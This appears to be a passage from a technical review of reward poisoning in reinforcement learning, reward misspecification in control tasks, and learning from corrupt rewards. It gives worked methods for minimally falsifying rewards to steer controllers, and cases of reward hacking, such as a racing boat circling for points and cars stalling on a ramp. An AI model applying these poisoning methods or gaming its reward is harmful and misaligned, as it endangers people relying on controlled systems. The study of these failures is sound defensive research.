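In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied a controller that learns from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner uses these records to estimate the rewards and the effects of its actions, and then calculates the best policy. Before learning starts, an attacker changes some of the rewards but nothing else in the records.

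Their smallest example has two states, A and B. In each state the controller can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying has a value of 10 and moving has a value of 9. The data contain four records, one for each action in each state. The attacker wants the controller to move every time, and wants the value of moving to exceed the value of staying by at least 1 so that the result is not a near-tie.

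The smallest change that achieves this swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. Ma and colleagues measure the size of the attack by its *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the norm is 2.

They also applied potential-based reward shaping to the same records. It lowered all four rewards by 1, again a change with norm 2, and the controller still stayed in every state. The shaping lowered the rewards for staying and moving equally, whereas the attack lowered one and raised the other.

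Ma and colleagues also proved bounds on the smallest sufficient attack. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the value of a target action falls short of the best alternative, plus the lead that the attacker wants. If one measures an attack by its largest change to any single reward, the cheapest attack satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\;\le\;\text{largest change}\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta.$$

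In the two-state example, Δ is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the exact threshold is 1. For the reservoir with no extra lead, Δ is 35.32, so the bounds are 3.53 and 31.8, and the exact threshold is 17.66, about halfway between them. The lower bound is Huang and Zhu's radius.

These bounds do not depend on the number of records. More records mean more rewards to falsify, so the total change grows, but the attacker doesn't need to change any single reward by more. Collecting more data through the same compromised channel is therefore a weak defence.

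An attacker can also succeed by changing a single reward. In another experiment, a simulated robot crosses a grid to a goal. Entering most squares gives a reward of −1, entering certain others gives −10, and reaching the goal gives 2. The robot's best route avoids the −10 squares, but the attacker wanted it to take a shorter route through two of them. Raising one reward by 3.27 was enough, although the absolute values of all the recorded rewards add up to 105. The attacker raised the reward for an action that the robot could repeat forever once it had reached the goal. This made arriving early valuable enough to outweigh the two penalties on the shorter route.

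### A vehicle that stops in the wrong place

The main experiment by Ma and colleagues uses *linear-quadratic control*, a standard method for systems with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus some noise. The cost is quadratic, such as the squared distance from a target. The best action is then a linear function of the state.

The simulated vehicle's state consists of four numbers, two for its position on a plane and two for its velocity. Its controller chooses a force in each direction. The true cost grows with the squared distance from the origin, the squared speed and the squared force. The learner had records of 400 steps in which the vehicle moved under random forces. The policy it learned from the true rewards drives the vehicle to the origin and stops it there.

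The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near the point (0, 1) instead. The falsified rewards led the learner to a policy whose force in the *y* direction is approximately

$$-1.35\,y-2.42\,v_y+1.35,$$

where $v_y$ is the velocity in that direction. The first two terms are almost the same as in the policy learned from the true rewards. The attack added the constant 1.35, so the force is now zero when the vehicle is at rest at *y* = 1. Stopping there has a true cost of 0.5 per step, whereas stopping at the origin costs nothing.

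The attack changed the rewards by a norm of 0.73, about 0.65% of the original rewards' norm of 112.94. Per step, the typical change was about 0.04, and the typical reward was about 5.6 in absolute value.

Ma and colleagues then minimized the total change to the rewards instead of its norm. This altered only 10 of the 400 rewards and was just as effective. The ten rewards changed by about 0.54 on average, roughly a tenth of a typical reward.

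### Why small coherent changes work and noise does not

The learner fits a single quadratic cost function, with only 18 adjustable numbers, to the rewards from all 400 steps. If the changes to the rewards follow a pattern that such a function can express, the fit reproduces the pattern. Random noise mostly has no such pattern, so the fit averages it out.

One can see the difference with a single position *y* and a true cost of *y*²/2, which is lowest at 0. Suppose the 400 recorded positions lie symmetrically around 0, with a typical distance of 1 from it. The attacker subtracts 0.1*y* from every recorded cost. The learner then fits

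$$\tfrac12y^2-0.1\,y,$$

which is lowest at *y* = 0.1, so the destination moves by 0.1. Now suppose each cost instead contains independent noise with a typical size of 0.1. The coefficient of *y* is then typically wrong by 0.1 / √400 = 0.005, and the destination moves by about 0.005. The coherent change is 20 times as effective as noise of the same size. With 40,000 records it would be 200 times as effective, because only the noise averages out.

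The attacker also has a choice of false cost functions, since many of them lead to the same policy. Ma and colleagues' attacker searches among these for the one that changes the recorded rewards least. If the records cover only a small region, the change can be very small. Suppose all the recorded positions lie between 2.8 and 3.2, and compare the true cost with a false one:

$$\tfrac12y^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac34(y-1)^2+\tfrac32.$$

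The true and false costs have the same value, 4.5, and the same slope at *y* = 3. They differ by (*y* − 3)²/4, which is at most 0.01 at any recorded position. Yet the true cost is lowest at *y* = 0 and the false cost is lowest at *y* = 1. At *y* = 0, where there is no record, the false cost is wrong by 2.25.

A small change in the records can therefore produce a large error in states the controller later reaches, much like the reward model's error on flushing in the previous section. The norm of 0.73 in the vehicle experiment likewise measures the change only on the 400 recorded steps.

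### Thresholds and gradual shifts

The reservoir and the vehicle respond differently to small falsifications of the reward. In the reservoir, false costs that stay below the relevant threshold leave every action unchanged. The controller has only two actions at each level, and at the highest level one is much better than the other. The vehicle's controller can choose any force, so even a tiny coherent change in the rewards shifts the force slightly, and a larger change shifts it further.

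Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, proved that small falsifications of the cost function change the policy by at most a constant times the size of the falsification. Their 2020 book chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, contains a similar result for a learner that estimates the cost of a fixed policy. The error that the attack adds to the estimates is at most proportional to the size of the attack.

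A proportional limit rules out sudden jumps, but its constant can be large enough to make a small falsification dangerous. In the 2022 paper, Huang and Zhu simulated a vehicle that moves in three dimensions and should return to the origin. They falsified the costs in 400 records, and the norm of the change was 2.296% of the norm of the true costs. The controller learned to steer the vehicle to the point (1, 0, −1), which they treated as dangerous, and keep it there.

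Huang and Zhu also attacked a controller that learned while it was running. The attacker replaced each cost as it arrived, and over about 22 policy updates the controller settled close to the same wrong policy. Huang and Zhu describe the false costs as close to the true ones, but this isn't equally true everywhere. At the dangerous position, the true cost is 2 per step, while their formula for the false cost gives only about 0.58. The resemblance is closer when the vehicle is far from its target or applying strong forces, because the costs are much larger then.

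When the cost must be quadratic, an attacker cannot induce some policies, although suitable false costs exist for any policy when the rewards are separate entries in a table, as in the reservoir. Suppose a vehicle's position *x* changes by *u* at each step, and its destination is at zero. For any quadratic cost with positive weights on *x*² and *u*², the best action moves the vehicle part of the way to its destination. The policy *u* = −1.5*x* overshoots by half the distance each time and also brings the vehicle to rest at zero eventually, but no such cost makes it the best policy. Huang and Zhu give a test that an attacker can use to check in advance whether a given linear policy is attainable.

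The percentages for the reservoir and the vehicles are not directly comparable. The reservoir's 17.66 is the largest change in any single cost, while the vehicles' 0.65% and 2.296% describe whole sets of records, in which a few large rewards can dominate the total. The controllers also differ in type. A reservoir controller that could set the valve to any opening might respond gradually, like the vehicle, and a vehicle with only two possible forces would have gaps between its actions.

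### What the attacker has to know

The attacks in these examples need a lot of information. To calculate the smallest effective falsification of the reservoir's costs, the attacker must know the true costs and the transition probabilities. Huang and Zhu call this an omniscient attacker. They also define attackers who see only what the controller sees, only past costs, or nothing. The reservoir example does not show what these weaker attackers could achieve.

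Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who has all the records and knows how the learner will use them, including its estimate of how actions affect the state. An insider, or someone who has broken into the database, might know this. They also assume that the attacker can change any reward by any amount and that nobody inspects the data afterwards.

The models are simple too. The model reservoir has three levels and one valve, while real reservoirs have far more and, as Huang and Zhu point out, are often part of a connected system. The vehicles follow linear equations and have no obstacles to avoid. These studies show that small falsifications can be enough to mislead controllers in such systems, and they provide a way to calculate how much falsification is needed. They do not show how often a working plant would be as easy to mislead as the vehicle or as hard as the reservoir.

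Protecting the rewards alone would not stop a related attack. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) describes an attack that falsifies the recorded states and leaves the costs unchanged. The attacker looks for a false description of the system under which the target policy would be best, then replaces the sensor readings with ones that fit this description. In a simulated system with four state variables, the learner arrived at almost exactly the attacker's policy. This attack also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the learner, and that the learner already knows the correct cost function and does not estimate it from the altered data.

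Other attacks require less knowledge. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks that work even when the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the effects of the actions. Falsifying the rewards in a small fraction of the training steps caused widely used deep learning methods, including deep Q-learning, PPO and SAC, to learn poor policies in standard control problems and on simulated robots. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) shows that an attacker who lacks the same knowledge, and can falsify rewards only to a limited extent, can lead such learners towards policies of the attacker's choice.

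Attackers can also target recorded data or the timing of rewards. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on recorded data that makes successful behaviour look poor and vice versa. It also reports that consistently shifting rewards in time can slow learning substantially, even when the system verifies secure timestamps.

A simple rule may be enough to mislead a learner. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers a controller for a wireless network that uses a panel to redirect radio signals. When the controller is doing well, meaning that its estimated value exceeds a threshold, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a number below 1. Unlike a uniform rescaling, this does harm because only good behaviour triggers the change. In the tank, an attacker could multiply the reward by 0.4 whenever the controller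 had been venting regularly. Regular venting would then appear to earn 0.4 per step, less than the 0.5 from holding. The attacker in the wireless network still needs to know how the network behaves and which learning algorithm the controller uses.

### How often the attacker has to lie

When a controller learns while it runs, the effort of attacking it depends on both how much the attacker changes each reward and how many rewards the attacker has to falsify.

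In the tank, an attacker who wants the controller to hold can report a reward of 0.4 instead of 1 each time it vents and leave the reward for holding unchanged. Holding then appears to earn more, so the controller soon vents only when it explores. As it explores less, the attacker has to falsify rewards less and less often, even if the attack continues for years.

The same approach works in the reservoir. The attacker reports a cost of 102 instead of −5 for opening the valve at the highest level, and 7 instead of 0 for opening it at the lowest, and reports every other cost truthfully. Shutting the valve at the highest level still appears to cost 150 in total, but opening it now appears to cost 151. The change of 107 is six times the 17.66 needed when the attacker changes every cost, but the attacker rarely has to make it once the controller has learned to keep the valve shut.

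*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether this kind of attack is possible. A task is called vulnerable to a given target policy if the average falsification the attacker needs per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, and robust if the attacker has to keep falsifying at a steady rate. The test checks whether the attacker can make every other action look worse by some fixed margin while leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged.

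Their theory covers tasks in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. A table is a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair. If the test also limits how far each reward may change, it reproduces an earlier result for tables, that an attack fails below a critical size.

When different actions share features, an attacker cannot teach the learner some policies by falsifying rewards, so a task can be robust against one target policy and vulnerable to another. Suppose a learner represents each valve setting only by how far the valve is open, and assumes that the action value changes linearly with the opening. A straight line cannot peak in the middle, so no false reward can teach this learner to prefer a half-open valve, but an attacker could still teach it to prefer a fully open one.

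Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers first trained a program to find features that approximately describe each task. They collected 100 of the resulting models that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust, then attacked each model for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Attacker's target | Attack succeeded where the test predicted success | Attack failed where the test predicted failure |
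|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running robot (Half-Cheetah) | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Car in a valley (MountainCar) | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold it at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

These figures measure whether the controller learned the attacker's policy. When the researchers measured whether the total falsification levelled off, the predictions were right for 100% of the vulnerable models and 92% to 95% of the robust ones. The attack therefore sometimes succeeded where it was predicted to fail, most often for the car. However, a finite run cannot show for certain whether the total would eventually level off.

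The verdict applies to the learned model of a task, with one set of features and one target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that a guarantee for the model may not hold for the original task. Different training runs also gave different verdicts for the same task, so an engineer who gets the verdict "robust" for a pendulum could get the opposite verdict from another run.

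## What do badly specified rewards do in control tasks?

A controller can also learn a harmful policy when nobody has falsified its rewards, because the designers misspecified them.

### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known example is the boat-racing program from the first section, which circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how this happened. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress towards the finish. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a program with a high score would also race well. The lagoon had three targets that reappeared after each hit, and the program timed its circles to hit them as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher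 than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, so the boat gained points on every lap. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, argue that the course mattered too, and that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. They report a similar case from the battle game StarCraft II, where programs were rewarded for damaging enemy shields. The shields regenerate, so the programs let them recover and then damaged them again.

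The boat's reward was wrong in only a few places. Most targets lay along the route, so rewarding the boat for hitting them did little harm. Only the repeated hits in the lagoon earned points without moving the boat along the route, but the boat stayed there.

### Nine misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures systematically. They wrote nine *proxy rewards*, each a plausible substitute for a true reward, and trained controllers on them in four simulations:

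- **Traffic:** The controller sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers.
- **Epidemic:** The controller tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Glucose:** Every five minutes, the controller decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
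- **Riverraid:** The controller flies a plane in an Atari game.

The researchers then measured the true reward each controller earned. To vary the controllers' capability, they changed the number of neural network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
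| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes, but not abruptly |

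In the abrupt cases, the controller switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size, so the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward dropped.

Proxies that differed only in their weights did harm in only one case out of four. Proxies that added, omitted or replaced a quantity did harm in three cases out of four, and the one proxy that covered only part of the road also did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies for the study, the results do not show how often real rewards fail.

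Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so the experiments also varied the precision of the controller's actions, the quality of its information and the length of its training. In traffic, rounding accelerations to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, more testing gave the controller better information, and the true reward tended to fall slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm with that proxy.

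### How stopping a car raises the average speed

In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commuting times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let the automated cars merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger networks stop the automated cars on the ramp permanently. This raises the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer slow down for merging cars. It also raises the average commuting time, because the people in the stopped cars never arrive.

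Average speed and average commuting time can both rise when a car stops on the ramp instead of merging. As a made-up example, suppose 20 cars have to travel 3 km and one of them starts on the ramp. If it merges, every car averages 27 metres per second and takes 111 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds, and the average speed rises to 28.5 metres per second. If the stopped car then takes an hour to complete the trip, the average commuting time rises to 275 seconds. One stopped car can lower the average speed of 20 cars by at most a twentieth, but the time it adds to the average keeps growing for as long as it waits.

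This error is large in a few states. Rewarding speed and rewarding short commuting times favour much the same actions while every car keeps moving, but different actions when a car stands still.

The epidemic proxy also goes wrong mainly in particular situations. Larger networks imposed strict rules early, before many people were in intensive care. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules without visible illness may cause public unrest, which the proxy did not account for.

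In the glucose task, by contrast, the error is small and occurs at almost every step. The proxy ignores the price of insulin, about $0.32 per unit. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues calculated that the extra insulin cost more than the avoided emergency visits would have, at $1,350 each. Their comparison assumes a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment, and would then see no error in the reward.

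Even the harmful proxies were usually positively correlated with the true reward when Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs of each controller, and the correlation was often still high after training. The exception was speed in the merging task, which correlated negatively. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks. In each task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary starting policy, but training on the proxy still led to behaviour that exploited its faults. As with the learned rewards discussed earlier, a proxy's agreement with the true reward on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that the two will agree on the behaviour that training produces.

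An abrupt change is also hard to detect without measuring the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted controller. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

### Does a crash score higher than staying parked?

Nobody knows the correct reward for a car crash, so engineers cannot directly measure the error in a driving reward, but they can check which decisions it favours. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for the rewards used in published research on learned driving.

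"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the total reward a car would receive in two cases. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which both totals could be calculated gave a higher total to the drive that ends in a crash.

One of the seven reward functions came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It mainly gives 1 point for each metre of progress, and total damage to the car subtracts only 0.00002 points. On a 1 km route, the trip that ends in a crash therefore earns about 501 points, while the parked car earns 0.

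Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more on average. One of the two rewards that had passed the first test was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A car that waits until the time limit of 20 seconds gets −1. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 0.8, while a crash halfway across earns −10.1. If *p* is the probability of success, crossing and waiting are equally good when

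$$0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p)=-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx0.835.$$

With this reward, trying to cross is better than waiting even if almost one attempt in six ends in a collision. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this rate means one collision every 110 metres.

Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash about once per kilometre and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues estimated that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies that those drivers crash about once every 2,000 km. The CARLA reward gives a car about 1,000 per kilometre, so the penalty for a crash would have to exceed about two million for staying parked to score higher than driving with those drivers' collision rate.

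This method tests decisions because it uses only the order of the totals. It can also find errors that are hard to see in an average. A crash is the most important step of a trip but only one among hundreds, so a reward can be reasonable for nearly all of the trip and still be wrong by a factor of thousands at the crash.

Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the speeds and route lengths for these calculations, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. They also left out discounting, which they regard as part of the learning method, not the task. Their results therefore describe the task that each reward defines, and a car trained with discounting might behave differently.

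A designer might also defend a small crash penalty because a beginner crashes often, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to a realistic level as the driving improves.

Eight research teams answered a question about how they had designed their rewards for self-driving cars, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This method can hide a faulty reward, because a car that has not yet learned to exploit the fault may drive well.

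### Driving and heating since 2025

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation of the field. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Roach, a popular learned driver for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for the right speed, position and direction. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA often have long red phases and short green ones, and some cars learned to wait through the green phase for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light.

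Here the error is small at each step. Stopping at a red light is correct, and waiting through a short green phase loses only a few seconds of the speed reward. The harm comes when the car keeps repeating the choice and so makes no progress.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on the share of the route the car completes. Minor violations, such as speeding, multiply the reward by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the trip. A car can complete only 100% of its route, so, unlike the boat, it cannot collect rewards without limit.

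In building control, a typical reward penalizes energy use and discomfort, with discomfort multiplied by a weight *w*. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 in a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. At low weights, the best policy under this reward was never to turn on the heating. Discomfort over two weeks reached 2,390 kelvin-hours, or about 7 °C outside the comfort range on average.

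A small change in the weight *w* can cause a large change in behaviour because the penalty grows in proportion to the discomfort. Suppose that keeping the house one degree warmer for an hour uses energy that lowers the reward by 0.1. If *w* is 0.09, each degree of heating removes a penalty of only 0.09, so the controller does not heat at all. If *w* is 0.11, the controller heats until the house is comfortable. A small error in the reward at every step can reverse the policy like this whenever two actions are nearly equal in value.

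In the simulated house, the cost of heating varied with the weather, so the change was spread over weights mostly between 0.05 and 0.4. Errors above that range mattered much less. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased energy use by only 3% to 9%, depending on the algorithm.

Engineers often have little basis for choosing the weight. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of learned heating and cooling, in which 68 of the rewards had weights chosen by trial. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) warns that such weights may not transfer from one setting to another. Both papers discuss treating comfort as a hard constraint instead. In the simulated house, however, the controllers could not meet the constraint at every step, and in practice it worked like a very large weight.

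### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the rewards, which is the main change since the older studies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The robot trained on the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

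Rewards found this way often lead to higher benchmark scores than human-written ones. But most of these methods use the benchmark score to choose between rewards, so a fault in the score can affect the final robot even if no reward contains an obvious mistake.

Researchers found badly specified rewards in two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available score, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable scores, so the fault lay in the scoring, not the training. The score largely ignores how the robot moves, so the error affects most of the task.

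Another simulated robot, which had to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. This error is hard to see on video because it lasts only a few moments. Two of the paper's authors rated whether robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score in a set of simple handling tasks, but only 0.36 in the care tasks. These figures are rough because there were no other raters, but a method that uses a vision model to judge video of the robot could easily miss the same problem.

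### Do more capable optimisers make the error worse?

Pan and colleagues conclude that more capable controllers often earn a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and they expect the problem to grow as models do. Their merging task shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller has three possible policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Drive clumsily | 10 | 10 |
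| Merge well | 50 | 50 |
| Block the ramp | 60 | 0 |

A weak learner may find only the first two policies and choose to merge well. A stronger learner with the same flawed reward also finds the third and blocks the ramp. A successful test with a small network therefore does not show that the reward is safe for a larger one.

If blocking the ramp had a proxy return of 40 instead, the reward would still be wrong, but a stronger learner would do no harm. This may be why four of the nine proxies caused no trouble as networks grew. In the version of Riverraid that penalised shooting, larger networks even earned more true reward. They flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. (Some controllers did exploit a bug that stopped the plane while the game continued.)

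The learner's capability can also make no difference. In the tank with the biased meter, even the simplest learner finds the wrong action. In the simulated house, Liebeskind and colleagues compared two learning algorithms with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building. All three could reach nearly the same combinations of energy use and discomfort, and at a weight of 2 their energy use differed by at most 2%. Changing the weight had a much larger effect than changing the algorithm.

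When Jaeger and colleagues made each training update use four times as many recorded steps, Roach's reward produced a driving score of 2 out of 100 instead of 34. The cars had got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes, which earned good rewards for position and direction but poor ones for speed. A better optimiser would have found a policy with a higher reward, so these results don't support the claim that better optimisation does harm.

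With the simpler reward, the same change raised the driving score from 21 to 38. In a further test, Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps, again with larger updates, and the score rose from 31 to 64. More optimisation helps when the policy with the highest reward also has the highest driving score, and they had designed this reward to meet that condition.

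Work on language models gives mixed evidence on whether greater capability reduces the problems caused by badly specified rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse AI-written programs do on hidden tests than on tests the models could see. More capable models had smaller gaps, though even the best had one. They were better at working out what the tests were for, which a heating controller cannot do if it receives only a number. Language models that design rewards do receive a description of the task, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger design methods will widen the gap between a robot's score and natural behaviour, unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

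## Can a learner tell that its reward signal is wrong?

A controller's values can fit its readings perfectly even when the readings are wrong, as in the example of the tank with the biased meter. The controller might do better if it treated the readings as unreliable, but only if it can assume something about how they go wrong.

### A decision process with corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues built their 2017 model to study this problem. Their *corrupt reward decision process* has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, and a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state. It also has a *corruption function*, which turns the true reward into the observed one. If *r*(*s*) is the true reward in state *s* and $C_s$ is the corruption function there, the learner observes

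$$\hat r(s) = C_s\bigl(r(s)\bigr).$$

For the house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in rooms where the sensor works.

The learner has access to its current state and the observed reward, but not to the true rewards or the corruption function. For those, it has only a list of worlds that it might be in. Everitt and colleagues judge a learner by its regret over *t* steps, without discounting later rewards, in the world on that list where the regret is largest.

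### Why every world has a mirror image

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 0.8 when it cleans and 1 when it stands in the shower. At least two worlds fit these readings:

| Activity | Sensor reading | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A the shower breaks the sensor, while in world B the shower reading is right and the cleaning reading is wrong. Each true reward in world B is 1 minus the corresponding true reward in world A.

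The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Say it cleans for a fraction *f* of 100 steps. In world A it earns 80*f* and could have earned 80, so it loses 80(1 − *f*). In world B it earns 100 − 80*f* and could have earned 100, so it loses 80*f*. The two losses add up to 80 for every *f*, so the robot loses at least 40 in one of the worlds, no matter how long it experiments or how well it reasons.

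The general proof has the same steps. Take any world and give its mirror image the true reward 1 − *r*(*s*) in every state. Choose the mirror's corruption function so that it turns 1 − *r*(*s*) into the reading that the original world produces from *r*(*s*). All readings then match. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest total true rewards that any policy can earn in the original world over *t* steps, and let *G* be what the learner earns there. Its regret is *M* − *G*. In the mirror world it earns *t* − *G*, and the best policy earns *t* − *m*, so its regret is

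$$(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m.$$

The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so one of them must be at least (*M* − *m*)/2. The worst possible policy in the original world has regret *M* − *m*. Applying the argument to the world where *M* − *m* is largest shows that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

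The theorem assumes that any true reward can occur with any corruption function. Under that assumption, the readings carry no information about the true reward, so learning fails. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that any proposed solution must assume some restriction on the faults.

One possible restriction is on how often the reward channel goes wrong. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* considers a channel in which an adversary replaces each reward with probability ε, and shows that two worlds with different true rewards can still look identical to the learner. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and every reward is 0 or 1. In one world the true reward is 1 half the time, and the adversary always substitutes 1. In the other, the true reward is 1 about 61% of the time, and the adversary always substitutes 0. The learner observes a 1 in 55% of steps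 in both worlds. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean true rewards of two such worlds can differ by at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.11 here. A learner that knows ε can therefore still tell that one action is better than another if their mean observed rewards are far enough apart.

### Why a few faulty states are enough

A fault like the one in the shower has a different pattern, because it affects every reading in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore limited the number of rooms with faults and made the task easy in other ways. The robot can reach every room, never gets trapped and can stay in any room. Rooms with high true rewards are also common: at least half the rooms where faults are possible have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on.

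Everitt and colleagues then examined two idealised learners. One maximises the observed reward, as Q-learning does in the long run. The other treats readings as possibly corrupt evidence about which world it is in. It starts by assigning a probability to each possible world (the *prior*), then updates these probabilities as readings arrive and chooses the policy with the highest expected *true* reward. They proved that both learners can have nearly the largest possible regret, even if at most two rooms are faulty.

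Suppose a house has 100 rooms, with reward readings of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. A Bayesian learner visits them all and then settles in the room that its beliefs favour, say the one that reads 1.00. Now suppose that room is really worth 0.01, and the room that reads 0.01 is really worth 1. Only two rooms are faulty, and good rooms are as common as before. The readings have not changed, so the learner makes the same choice. It earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 0.99 per step for as long as it runs.

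Whichever room the learner favours, there is a possible world in which it does badly. If it discounts high readings and settles in the room that reads 0.60, that room's true value may also be 0.01. If it discounts them so heavily that it chooses the room that reads 0.01, it does badly in the world where every reading is correct.

More experience doesn't help, because the robot can measure a room's reward only from inside that room, where the fault is. No other reading ever contradicts an inflated one. (With decoupled feedback, a learner can also get information about a room while it is somewhere else.)

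The proof assumes that the prior gives every world on the list some probability and that, for at least one set of readings, it leaves the learner with a single favourite room. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet the second condition, though some highly uniform ones may not. Choosing a prior carefully therefore doesn't protect against the worst case. The learner is vulnerable because it always ends up in one predictable room, so choosing at random among the rooms with high readings, as in quantilisation, can help.

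The theorem concerns the worst world on the list, which may be very unlikely under the prior. The Bayesian learner does as well as any learner could when performance is averaged over the worlds in its prior. If two rooms picked at random had swapped readings, the room that reads 1.00 would be one of them only 2% of the time. But real faults are not always random. A short circuit that holds the sensor at its maximum always gives the faulty room the highest reading, so a learner that looks for high readings will find that room.

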